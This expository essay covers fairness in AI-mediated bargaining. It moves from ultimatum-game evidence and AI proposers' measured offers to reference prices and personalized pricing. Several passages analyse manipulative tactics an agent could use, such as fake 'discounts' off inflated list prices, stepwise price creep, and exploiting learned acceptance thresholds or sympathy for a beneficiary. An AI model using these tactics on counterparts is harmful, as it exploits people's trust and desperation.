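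In 100 simulated sales to a GPT-4 buyer, the two parties' gains differed by $120 on average when the seller aimed for fairness, compared with $570 when GPT-4 was the seller. In negotiations with 30 people, the difference was $300, compared with $610 for GPT-4. The seller aiming for fairness also got a higher average price from people, $13,032 compared with GPT-4's $12,702. Shea and Yu excluded conversations in which a person walked away from a profitable deal, which they considered irrational, so the results are less informative about how people react to terms they dislike.

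The system is also easy to exploit. On its last turn, it will sell for $100 above its limit, so a buyer who knows this and waits can get $900 of the $1,000 surplus. Shea and Yu prove that their method reaches the egalitarian solution on average, but only if its estimate of the surplus is unbiased and the counterpart also aims for an outcome with essentially the properties that single out the egalitarian solution. The proof therefore covers only counterparts who already want an equal split.

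The Nash system by Singh and colleagues avoids the problem of hidden limits by taking them as inputs, along with a budget and a weight for each party's priorities. It doesn't exchange offers. On Deal or No Deal, a collection of negotiations over books, hats and balls, it reached 88.67% of the best possible Nash product, compared with 67.47% without its steering penalty. The negotiators there didn't know each other's valuations, but the system gets information about both parties' valuations. The data also exclude talks that ended without a deal.

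In the same study, training on human negotiations wasn't enough to reach the Nash solution. On the CaSiNo dataset, in which people bargain over food, water and firewood for a camping trip, a network trained to imitate the human outcomes scored 0.03%, compared with 54.24% for the steered system.

Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, points out two further weaknesses of the Nash solution: it is undefined when no available deal is acceptable to both parties, and it relies on the values they declare. Singh's newer system also uses the conversation to infer what the parties want, and it always produces a recommendation because it works with payoffs on a continuous scale. But the real deal closest to those payoffs may leave someone worse off than no deal. If the parties can't split a tent and no available trade suits both, for example, the better advice is to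 walk away.

### The same rule with different estimates

Suppose both principals want a fair deal and even agree on what fair means. Their agents can still fail to trade, as Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows with a mathematical model. The seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of the item's value, and the buyer's agent insists on at least a share *σ*. Each applies its rule to its own estimate of what the item is worth to the buyer, *m*ₛ for the seller's agent and *m*ᵦ for the buyer's. They can trade only if

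(1 − *η*)*m*ₛ ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*ᵦ.

Suppose a software licence costs the seller nothing to supply, and both agents think the buyer should keep 20% of its value. The seller's agent thinks the licence is worth $1,000 to the buyer, so it charges $800. The buyer's agent thinks it is worth $900, so it will pay at most $720. There is no sale, although both agents believe the buyer would gain at either price. When both agents favour the same share for the buyer, trade fails whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate of the licence's value.

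Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not help, because nobody disputes that. Evidence for the $1,000 estimate might help if it persuades the buyer's agent to raise its own estimate, but Xie warns that a seller can also use such evidence just to justify a higher price. A simpler solution is for one side to concede a little. If the seller's agent offers the buyer 30% instead of 20%, the price is $700 and the sale goes through.

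### Two fair rules and no deal

The parties in the hall example could reach an impasse even though both knew all the numbers. The film company might insist on the Nash solution, which gives it 60 days and a gain of 60, while the dance school insists on the egalitarian solution, which gives it 80 days and a gain of 40. The lease lasts only 120 days, so they can't both have what they want. If neither gives way, both get nothing, though each can defend its demand with a well-known theory of fairness. Each may also have chosen its theory because it gains more under it.

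Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They use "normative disagreement" to mean disagreement over which principle to use when choosing among deals that benefit everyone. Their simplest example is a game in which two people want to attend a concert together. Bach gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, Stravinsky gives them 2 each, and they get nothing if they go to different concerts. Bach has the larger total, while Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. Tossing a coin to choose the concert gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. This is the Nash solution because it maximizes the product of their average payoffs.

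If the game were symmetric, every impartial rule would lead to the same coin toss. The rules give different results when the parties' positions differ, as they do in most commercial deals.

Stastny and colleagues trained software agents by trial and error, then paired agents that had trained separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the pairs typically cooperated. In asymmetric bargaining games, pairs trained on the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs trained on different standards did much worse. In a coin-collecting game, agents treated a counterpart's attempt at a fairer division as cheating and punished it.

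Their remedy was to give an agent a set of standards it would accept. When the agent detects that its counterpart is following a different standard, it chooses again from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that no standard in the set would explain. Coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets had nothing in common. However, a flexible agent can be exploited. If the film company's agent accepts either the Nash or the egalitarian solution and the school's agent accepts only the egalitarian one, they will settle on the egalitarian one, and the company gains 40 instead of 60. Every principal would then want its own agent to be the stubborn one, and two stubborn agents with different standards would again fail to agree.

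These experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs. If payoffs were hidden, it would be much harder to tell whether the other agent was using a different fairness standard or just being greedy.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

In his 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed a way to compromise without rewarding stubbornness. An agent should accept terms it considers unfair only if the counterpart also does worse than it would under terms the agent considers fair. Suppose you think payoffs of 12 for you and 12 for your counterpart, or (12, 12), are fair, your counterpart thinks (11, 13) is fair, and you each get 8 without a deal. If you agree to (11, 13), others learn that they can gain by claiming a self-serving idea of fairness. Agreeing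 to (10, 11) still leaves you both better off than no deal, but your counterpart gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have had under the terms you consider fair.

Often there is no such intermediate deal, because a price change that helps one party hurts the other. The agent can then accept an unfair offer with some probability. Suppose two parties have $100 to divide, $50 each is fair, and the proposer wants to keep $60. If the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 50/60, or about 83%, the proposer can expect slightly less than $50 and so gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* gives a formula in which the chance of acceptance falls as the proposer keeps more, so a proposer who tries to keep $90 would succeed about 55% of the time.

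Simpler policies work badly. If the responder accepts everything, a proposer who knows this will offer almost nothing. If the responder rejects everything below $50, two honest agents whose ideas of fairness differ by a cent will get nothing. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a later post about the same rule, adds that a low offer may be an honest mistake, which is a reason not to reduce the proposer's expected payoff to zero.

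The rule destroys value whenever someone makes an unfair offer. At an acceptance rate of 83%, the proposer expects $49.80 and the responder $33.20, so $17 is lost on average. Compared with a fair deal, the responder bears most of that loss, and it would have received $40 by accepting the offer. The responder benefits from the rule only if it leads proposers to make better offers.

In the hall example, the film company might propose the Nash deal to a school that considers the egalitarian deal fair. The school should accept slightly less than two thirds of the time, which lowers the company's expected gain from 60 to just under the 40 it would get from the egalitarian deal. The school's own expected gain is then only about 20.

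In the comments on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each party gets what the *other* party considers its fair gain. The film company would get the 40 that the school's standard gives it, and the school would get the 30 that the company's standard gives it. The company would use the hall for 40 days and the school for 60, and the hall would be empty for 20. Both do at least as well as with random acceptance. But the company's idea of fairness affects only the school's gain, so the company could declare that the school deserves 5 and lose nothing, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule a party that demands more always loses a little. Another commenter objected that a slightly spiteful party would make such a declaration.

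Yudkowsky's rule works only if the proposer knows about it in advance, since a secret policy of rejecting offers deters nobody. A rejection must also be final. If the proposer can repeat a $60–$40 offer once after a refusal, the chance that the responder accepts one of the two offers is 97%, and the proposer can expect about $58. Both parties would gain by reopening the talks after a refusal, so a human responder would find it hard to refuse to reopen them. A program could do so more easily, provided its principal can't override it.

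The proposer may also have other people to bargain with. Yudkowsky notes in the 2013 post that a worse deal doesn't deter a counterpart that can get the same deal again from someone else. Responders who accept low offers more often also weaken the deterrent. If a responder accepts $30 of the $100 with a probability of 70%, a proposer who keeps $70 can expect only $49. But in Yudkowsky's calculation, if more than one in 14 responders would accept that offer 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by demanding $70 from everyone. The other responders would have to reject such offers more often to make them unprofitable again.

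The rule also takes the fair division as given, and the agent must have the correct surplus to calculate how far an offer departs from that division. Suppose the second dealer's offer of $8,700 leads the car seller to ask for the new midpoint, $9,350. A buyer's agent that still uses $8,000 as the seller's minimum will calculate that the seller is trying to keep $1,350 of a $2,000 surplus. It will then reject the price slightly more than 26% of the time, even though the price splits the actual surplus equally.

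## Ultimatum games and the offer that earns most

Under Yudkowsky's rule, a program deliberately refuses some offers. People also turn down money when they consider the terms unfair, though they don't use a formula. Since 1982, economists have measured how often this happens, mostly with a game in which the players only have to settle how to divide a fixed sum. The results matter even for an AI negotiator that places no value on fairness, because it has a selfish reason to make a decent offer if its counterpart may reject a stingy one.

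### One offer, one answer

In the *ultimatum game*, an experimenter provides a sum of money, say $100, for two people to divide. One of them, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, an amount *x*. If the responder accepts, the responder gets *x* and the proposer keeps 100 − *x*. If the responder refuses, both get nothing and the game is over. Usually neither player knows who the other is.

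This is Rubinstein's haggling model with only one round. A responder who cares only about money prefers $1 to nothing, so a proposer who expects this offers $1 and keeps $99. If both players' utility is linear in money, the three bargaining solutions still give each player $50, because none of them depends on who makes the offer.

Güth and Kocher (2013) note in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* that any division can be an equilibrium, not only the one predicted for selfish players. If a responder will refuse anything under $40 and the proposer knows it, the proposer does best by offering $40, and the responder never has to carry out the threat. Theorists discard this outcome because a selfish responder would take $39, so the threat isn't credible. The experiments test whether real people would also accept the $39.

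### What people offer and refuse

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze reported the first ultimatum game experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). The sums were small, between 4 and 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the 21 proposers offered an average of 37% of the sum, and seven offered half. In a second round a week later, the average offer was 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

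*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the sum and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Experienced players offered slightly less. Refusal rates varied much more between studies than offers did.

Refusal rates vary sharply with the size of the offer. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, and that acceptance quickly approaches zero once offers drop below 20%. A few people also refuse offers of more than half.

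What counts as a fair offer also depends on how the players got their roles. In most experiments neither player has earned the money, so half is the obvious share to claim. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, and then offered responders about a third of the money. Businesses have usually done something to earn the surplus they bargain over, so the equal split may be a weaker norm in business than in the laboratory.

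The norm varies between societies too. Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered 26% on average, and responders hardly ever refused. Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists then studied 15 small-scale societies and found average offers between 26% and 58%. Groups that traded more in markets, or depended more on working together, tended to offer more. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders often refused offers above half, because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

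Comparisons between richer countries are harder to trust. Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that one well-known study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, while another found the reverse. In their own data, responders behaved differently across regions but proposers did not. An agent that has learned from American data how low an offer people will accept could therefore misjudge a counterpart elsewhere.

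In the 1982 experiment, one responder gave up only 1.20 marks by refusing an offer. Lisa Cameron tested larger sums in Indonesia by having people divide up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. Her working paper, *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1995), reports that responders seemed just as willing to refuse a given percentage of a large sum as of a small one. The finding is not settled, since Oosterbeek and colleagues count the version published in 1999 among the studies in which refusals became rarer as the stakes rose.

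In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues varied the sum by a factor of 1,000 in Indian villages, up to about a year's income. They designed the game to nudge proposers towards low offers, so that there would be enough of them to study. According to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders refused one offer in 24 when a year's income was at stake, but still refused more than a quarter when the stake was about a month's income.

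Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, surveyed this literature and found no consistent effect of stakes. They suggest that higher stakes may give proposers a reason to play safe but also make refusal more expensive for responders, and that these two effects may offset each other. At the very highest stakes the second effect seems to be stronger, in which case proposers' fear of refusal would protect responders least in the largest deals.

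### Dislike of the outcome or anger at the choice

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people refuse money because they dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones with less. If a person gets *a* and the other player gets *b*, the person's utility is

*U* = *a* − *α* · max(*b* − *a*, 0) − *β* · max(*a* − *b*, 0).

Here *α* measures how much the person minds being behind and *β* how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than *α*.

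Suppose the proposer offers *x* out of 100, and *x* is below 50. The responder would end up 100 − 2*x* behind, so accepting is worth *x* − *α*(100 − 2*x*). Refusing is worth 0, because both then have nothing. The responder therefore accepts if

*x* ≥ 100*α*/(1 + 2*α*).

The right-hand side is this responder's *acceptance threshold*, the smallest share they will accept. It is 25 for someone with an *α* of 0.5, 33.3 for an *α* of 1 and 40 for an *α* of 2. The threshold stays below 50 for any *α*, so everyone accepts an equal split. Each dollar the proposer gives away narrows the gap by two dollars, so a proposer with a *β* above 0.5 will offer half even with no risk of refusal.

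Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on the final amounts. Matthew Rabin suggested in 1993 that people also respond to intentions, and will pay to hurt someone who has treated them unkindly or to help someone who has been kind. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) tested this by varying the alternative to an offer of 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder. When the only alternative was 5 each, 44% of responders refused the 8–2 division. When the only alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10, 9% refused it. The formula predicts the same refusal rate in both cases. But 18% of responders refused 8–2 even when the proposer had no other option, which anger at the proposer's choice can't explain.

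Results from high-stakes games also favour Rabin's model. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula the threshold is a percentage of the total, so a person who refuses $20 out of $100 should also refuse $20,000 out of $100,000. Karagözoğlu and Urhan explain that in Rabin's model the satisfaction of returning an unkindness has an upper limit but the value of money does not, so refusals should become rare when the sums are large enough. This is roughly what happened in the Indian villages.

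The two explanations imply different tactics for a negotiator. If people object to the outcome, only better terms will help. If they object to the intention, an agent may get the same harsh terms accepted by making them look unavoidable, for example by blaming a company policy.

### Hidden and visible thresholds

A proposer with no taste for fairness still has to guess the responder's threshold. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the responder accepts an offer of *x*, the proposer should choose *x* to maximise

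(100 − *x*) × *P*(*x*).

Suppose the lowest offers people will accept, out of 100, are spread evenly between 0 and 40, and the proposer can't tell who will accept what. An offer of *x* up to 40 then succeeds with probability *x*/40, so the proposer earns (100 − *x*)*x*/40 on average. Offering 20 earns 80 half the time, or 40 on average. Offering 30 earns 52.5 on average, and offering 40 earns 60 for certain. The best offer is 40, because everyone accepts it and offering more only reduces what the proposer keeps.

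Real refusal rates lead to a similar answer. Güth and Kocher report that proposers earn most by offering either half or around 40%. So the average offer in the meta-analysis, 40.4%, is about what we would expect from entirely selfish proposers who understand responders well.

Proposers may not be entirely selfish. In the dictator game, where the other player has no power to refuse, people still give away 28% on average, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel. An AI agent that only maximises its principal's gain has no such generosity, so only the risk of refusal restrains it in the ultimatum game.

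Now suppose the proposer can read each responder's threshold. It offers each person exactly that amount, and they accept. The average threshold is 20, so the proposer keeps 80 on average instead of 60. The responders' average falls from 40 to 20. Someone with a threshold of 40 loses nothing, while someone with a threshold of 5 gets 5 instead of 40. When thresholds were hidden, the stubborn responders protected the accommodating ones, because the proposer had to offer everyone enough to satisfy the stubborn.

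Even crude information helps the proposer. If it can tell only whether each responder's threshold is above or below 20, its best offers are 40 to those above and 20 to those below. Again nobody refuses, and the proposer keeps 70 on average. This gives it half the benefit of knowing every threshold exactly. With four equal bands instead of two, it keeps 75 on average.

Fear of rejection therefore keeps offers fair only while the proposer doesn't know the least each person will accept, and a firm that bargains with thousands of people can estimate that from earlier answers. A low refusal rate doesn't show that offers are fair, because in the example nobody refuses whether everyone gets 40 or each person gets only the least they will take. Yudkowsky's random refusals don't depend on secrecy, but few people bargain that way.

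### How AI proposers divide the money

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper from February 2026, Araujo and Uhlig tested whether language models make profitable offers. They had six models divide sums from $10 to $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. The responders existed only in the prompt. Araujo and Uhlig ran most combinations 50 times and also asked each model what share it would accept as a responder.

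The last column of the table applies the example above to their results. It gives the expected earnings of a proposer who always made the model's average offer to people with hidden thresholds between 0 and 40.

| Model | Average offer (%) | Smallest share it would accept (%) | Expected earnings in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1 | 16.5 | 55 |
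| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | 32 |

GPT-5 mini comes closest to the textbook prediction and would earn the least, because most people would refuse its offers. Araujo and Uhlig reach a similar result by assuming that people refuse any offer under 25%. On that assumption, a person who follows GPT-5 mini's advice when making an offer to another person forfeits about 92% of what they could have earned.

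Mistral and the smaller Llama make the opposite mistake and give away well over half. Models mostly explained their generous offers as a way to avoid refusal. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 to an AI responder to make acceptance more likely. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite has made them too accommodating, though they caution that a model's stated reasons may not show how it arrived at its offer.

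The larger Llama's sensible-looking average combines two extremes. The model offered around 92% when it played for itself against another AI, and around 20% when it advised a person. Other prompt changes also had large effects. For four of the six models, each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the offer by 5 to 13 percentage points. Human offers vary much less with the stakes. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, offers fell by less than 6 points in total from the smallest stakes to the largest.

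Most of the models also offered more to people than to other AIs. The difference was 27 points for the DeepSeek model and between 7 and 13 for GPT-5 mini, Mistral and the smaller Llama. But Gemma offered people 24 points less.

Five of the six models are small enough to run on a consumer notebook, and a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, seems better calibrated. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), it made opening offers to people in a related game and offered exactly 40 points out of 100 in 253 of 260 cases.

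A designer can also build an agent that calculates the best offer. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to what the other players might want and update them after each acceptance or refusal. Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours.

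The Bayesian agents chose the trade with the highest expected gain, given the chance that somebody would accept it. This is the same calculation as (100 − *x*) × *P*(*x*), applied to chips. They typically asked for more chips than they gave. Other players often refused, but the Bayesian groups still gained the most. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, made concessions, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and were rarely refused. People tended to propose one-for-one swaps, which look fair even though a chip might be worth 10 cents to one player and $1 to another. The players couldn't see each other's values, so they may have settled for trading equal numbers of chips.

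Each kind of player traded only with its own kind, so the gains measure how much value each group created, not how much a Bayesian agent could extract from people. The Bayesian agents accept any trade that profits them, however lopsided, and the refusals among them came from wrong guesses about values. People also care how the gain is divided, so they would probably refuse more often.

### How people answer a machine

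Experimenters had machines make the offers long before language models existed. Sally Blount found in 1995 that responders would accept less when a random device had set the offer. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people refused unfair offers from a computer less often than the same offers from a person. Both results fit Rabin's view, since such machines have no intentions for people to resent.

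More recent findings are less consistent. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people played the ultimatum game repeatedly and refused disadvantageous offers from an AI *more* often than comparable offers from a person. In a 2022 study by Erlei and colleagues, many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when this cost them money.

Fu and colleagues ran an experiment at the University of Osaka in March 2026. The 78 participants, mostly undergraduates, played ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points, taking turns to make up to three offers in total. Each delay reduced the value of the first proposer's points to 60% and the other player's to 40%. If both players were selfish, the first proposer would open by offering 16 points. A third of the participants bargained with each other, and a third with GPT-5.4, whose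 points went to nobody. The rest also played against GPT-5.4, but participants in this group were sometimes paid what an AI agent had earned in another participant's game.

When the opening offer was below 50, responders accepted 85.3% of the offers from people and 86.0% of those from the AI, but 97.6% of the AI's offers when its earnings might go to a person. Proposers offered the AI about the same amount on average whether or not a person might receive its earnings (38.3 and 38.2 points, respectively), and they offered people 41.7 points.

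Nearly all the AI's offers were 40 points, so the experiment shows how people respond to a mildly unequal offer, not a greedy one. Refusing 40 could never earn a responder more, because even all 100 points in the second stage would have been worth only 40 after the discount. Yet responders rejected 18 opening offers from the AI whose points went to nobody, and each time they would have ended up with fewer points even if the AI had accepted their counteroffer.

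Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not fit this pattern well. When the AI's points were worthless, responders had nobody to fall behind, yet they refused as often as they did with people. When the AI played for a beneficiary, responders could fall behind that person, so refusals should have become more common, but they almost disappeared. A likelier explanation is that responders did not want to take money from a participant who had done nothing wrong.

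The evidence for this is thin, however. Each condition had only 26 participants, who each responded to about five opening offers. Fu and colleagues tried to avoid steering participants by telling them only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they had to work out for themselves that someone else's pay might too. Many said afterwards that the rule had not strongly affected their decisions.

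Commercial AI agents bargain on someone's behalf, so the condition with a beneficiary is the closest to practice. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, a firm's agent could remind counterparts that a person stands to gain, and so close its deals with lower offers. In the earlier example, if the reminder lowered the highest threshold from 40 to 30, the best offer would also fall to 30. The reminder may work better for a private seller than for a large retailer, because counterparts are unlikely to sympathize with shareholders the way a student in Osaka sympathizes with another student in the same experiment.

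## Reference prices and what the public calls a fair price

Players in an ultimatum game divide money that neither has bargained over before. Buyers and sellers usually have a price for comparison, such as what the buyer paid last time, the price on the tag, or what similar goods sell for. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) argued that people judge a price against a precedent of this kind, which it called the *reference transaction*. On this view, people judge fairness mostly by whether and why the terms have changed, rather than by how the deal divides the surplus.

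### What each side is entitled to

Between May 1984 and July 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver. They described something a made-up firm had done and asked whether it was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. No one heard more than five fairness questions, and different people answered questions that differed only in one detail.

In the best-known question, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard it, 82% called the increase unfair.

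Kahneman and colleagues explained the answers by a principle of *dual entitlement*. Customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms of the reference transaction, and the firm is entitled to its reference profit, the profit it normally makes on those terms. The firm may not increase its profit by denying the other side those terms. But it may protect its usual profit from a threat, even if the other side then bears the whole loss.

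| What the firm did | Called it unfair |
|---|---|
| Raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% |
| Paid 30 cents more for each lettuce and charged customers 30 cents more | 21% |
| Cut an employee's wage from $9 to $7 an hour because others nearby now worked for $7 | 83% |
| Paid $7 to a replacement after the $9 employee left | 27% |
| Cut wages by 5% during high unemployment while making money | 77% |
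| Made the same cut while losing money | 32% |
| Kept its price unchanged after its costs fell by $20 per table | 47% |
| Raised a rent by $40 a month more than planned because the tenant's new job was close by | 91% |

Most people accept a wage of $7 for a replacement worker but condemn it for the previous employee, because the replacement has no claim to the previous employee's wage. A firm may pass on a cost increase in full, and about half of the respondents also let it keep the benefit of a decrease. The increase must be in the cost of the goods on sale, since 79% objected when a grocer raised the price of peanut butter already in the shop because new stock would cost more.

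In another question, a landlord's costs have risen, and a tenant on a fixed income would have to move if the rent went up. Three quarters of respondents still accepted the increase, so their judgments were not based on charity. The tenant with the nearby job may well have been better off, but that landlord's only reason for charging the extra $40 was that the tenant was unlikely to leave.

The wording of a price can matter as much as the amount. When a popular car was in short supply, 71% of respondents objected to a dealer who started charging $200 above the list price, but only 42% objected to one who stopped giving a $200 discount. The customer pays $200 more in both cases. An agent that quotes an inflated list price and then "discounts" it could therefore seem fair without making a real concession.

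### The same questions, later and elsewhere

Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley put the snow-shovel question to Americans in the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 had left shops short of basic goods (*Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, 2021). Fewer than half called the increase to $20 unfair. Question order explained part of the difference from the Canadian result, because some people had already been asked about an increase from $15 to $50, which made $20 look mild. Among those who saw the $20 price first, 62% called it unfair, still well below the Canadian figure. Buccafusco and colleagues suggest that online auctions and surge pricing for flights and shared rides have made people more used to prices that follow demand.

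Larger increases still met strong resistance. About 43% thought it unfair to raise the price of hand sanitizer from $3 to $4, and 86% thought it unfair to raise it to $10. When the shop explained that the extra money would pay for staff leave, fewer than a fifth objected to the $4 price.

In *Price Gouging or Market Forces?*, Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis in late 2020 about price increases of around 30%. When higher demand was the reason, 56% of the Americans and 82% of the Israelis found the increase unacceptable. When lockdowns had caused supply shortages, the figures were 46% and 68%. The lower figures for shortages fit dual entitlement only loosely, since a shortage doesn't necessarily raise the seller's costs. In the Canadian survey, 63% objected when a grocer raised the price of scarce apples that had cost the grocer the usual amount.

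Price increases with no stated reason drew as much disapproval as those blamed on demand. An agent whose principal really faces higher costs should therefore mention them. But it can't assume an explanation will be enough, since most Israelis disapproved whatever the reason.

### Shortages, habits and bad precedents

Many economists think the public is wrong about the snow shovels. A higher price directs scarce goods to the people who will pay most and gives sellers a reason to bring in more. In *Is the Price Right?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022) asked 7,612 Americans and Canadians to compare a company's price increase after a surge in demand with a government price cap. Only 20.7% accepted the increase at first, but 43.5% did when the scenario stated that higher prices could bring in more supply. So some people object because they don't have this effect in mind, though most still objected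 when told about it.

Buccafusco and colleagues reply that willingness to pay also depends on how much money a person has, so the highest bidder does not always need the goods most. Of their respondents, 97% accepted a limit of one bottle of sanitizer per customer, while 82% called an auction unfair.

The economists' argument supports letting a market price rise for everyone, but it is much weaker as a defense of charging one buyer more because that buyer is stuck. When there is one car and one interested buyer, a higher price doesn't send the car to someone who values it more, and other sellers don't learn from it that cars are scarce. At most, the prospect of such profits might lead a few people to keep cars ready for desperate buyers.

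Another difficulty is that reference prices can change. Kahneman and colleagues say that precedent influences judgments of fairness because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just, and that people can come to accept terms they once resented. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, observed a similar pattern in an experiment with more than 800 vending machines. Some machines charged 3% or 6% more for three to six months. The number of customers fell at first, then recovered. When all the machines later offered the same discounted prices, a 10% higher past price was associated with 1% to 3% more revenue.

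A patient seller could exploit this by raising the price 3% ten times, waiting after each increase until customers are used to it, for a total increase of 34%. An agent meant to respect the norm should compare the total price increase since some earlier date with the total change in costs over the same period, not just look at the latest increase.

Old terms can also be unfair from the start. Suppose a supplier desperate for business agreed to $70 a unit while its competitors were getting $85. The supplier's costs haven't changed since, so a retailer's agent that treats $70 as the reference will reject any increase as unjustified. The supplier could reasonably answer that the proper reference is the market price of $85. Like the film company and the dance school, each side then has a defensible standard that favours it. Kahneman and colleagues limited their account to cases where the fairness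 of the reference transaction is not in dispute, and an agent's instructions would need the same limit.

### A rule for the car seller's agent

Kahneman and colleagues describe what people think is fair without endorsing it. Still, a designer could turn their account into instructions. The agent would first look for the reference transaction, which is normally the last one between the same parties. If there isn't one, or the parties agreed that its price was temporary, the agent would use the going price for similar goods. It would depart from the reference price only to cover a change in the cost of supplying this item, and would not charge more because the counterpart badly needs the deal.

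Suppose the car buyer and seller have never dealt with each other, and similar cars nearby sell for $8,800. The seller still won't accept less than $8,000, and the buyer still won't pay more than $10,000. Then the buyer's old car breaks down two days before a new job starts, and the buyer would now pay up to $11,000.

An equal split of the surplus puts the price at $9,000 before the breakdown and $9,500 after it, so the buyer pays $500 more because of bad luck. All three bargaining solutions give these prices because they count the buyer's desperation as extra surplus to share. Under the reference rule, the price is $8,800 both times.

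Most people in the telephone survey would probably side with the reference rule, given what they thought of the landlord, though the tenant had an existing lease and the car buyer is a stranger. Kahneman and colleagues also found an exception for things with an active resale market, such as houses and paintings. People think an owner may sell these for the highest price available, apparently because the buyer could resell at that price and so loses nothing. The exception would cover a price of $9,500 if all similar cars had gone up to that amount, but not if the seller charged it because of the breakdown, since the buyer could then resell the car for only about $8,800.

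Thomas Aquinas made much the same distinction in the thirteenth century, in a passage that Elias and colleagues quote. He argued that a seller who suffers no special loss by giving up an item should not charge extra for the buyer's advantage, because that advantage comes from "a circumstance affecting the buyer".

The two standards also differ in how much of a seller's added cost they pass on to the buyer. Suppose a new law makes the seller pay $300 for an inspection before any private sale. Under the reference rule, the price rises by the full $300, to $9,100. Under an equal split, it rises by only $150, because the seller's limit rises by $300 and the midpoint rises by half of that.

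The reference rule can leave the buyer with less than an equal split would. If similar cars sold for $9,700, a buyer with a limit of $10,000 would get $300 of the $2,000 surplus. The rule can also block a worthwhile sale. Suppose similar cars sell for $7,800 but the buyer can't reach the other sellers in time. The seller won't accept less than $8,000, and no change in costs justifies asking for more than $7,800. A sensible agent would ask for $8,000 and no more, whereas the price under an equal split would still depend on how desperate the buyer was.

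The reference rule is attractive for a program because it needs little private information. An agent can look up what similar cars sell for and keep the receipt for the inspection. Unlike an equal split, the rule doesn't depend on the buyer's limit, so a buyer gains nothing by hiding a breakdown.

The seller's agent still has to ignore what it learns about the buyer, which may be a lot. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) identifies a new way for sellers to discover what a buyer would pay, in which the buyer's own AI agent reveals it by faithfully acting out the buyer's character while shopping. For example, an agent that keeps asking whether the car is available tonight reveals that the buyer is in a hurry. The designer of the seller's agent could fix the target price before the conversation starts, using only comparable sales and costs. The designer could also rerun the same negotiation without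 any mention of the breakdown and check that the price stays the same.

### What individual prices earn and what they cost later

Following the rule means giving up money. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) measured how much was at stake for ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that was charging small businesses $99 a month. In 2015 ZipRecruiter quoted each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random. Dubé and Misra used the results to estimate how each business would respond to different prices, based on details such as its location and the benefits it offered its staff.

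They estimated that the best single price was $327, which would raise revenue per prospective customer from about $25 to $39, or 55%. Individual prices would raise it by another 19%, to about $47. Nearly all of this increase would be profit, because one more customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing. About two thirds of the total gain would come from charging everyone the same higher price.

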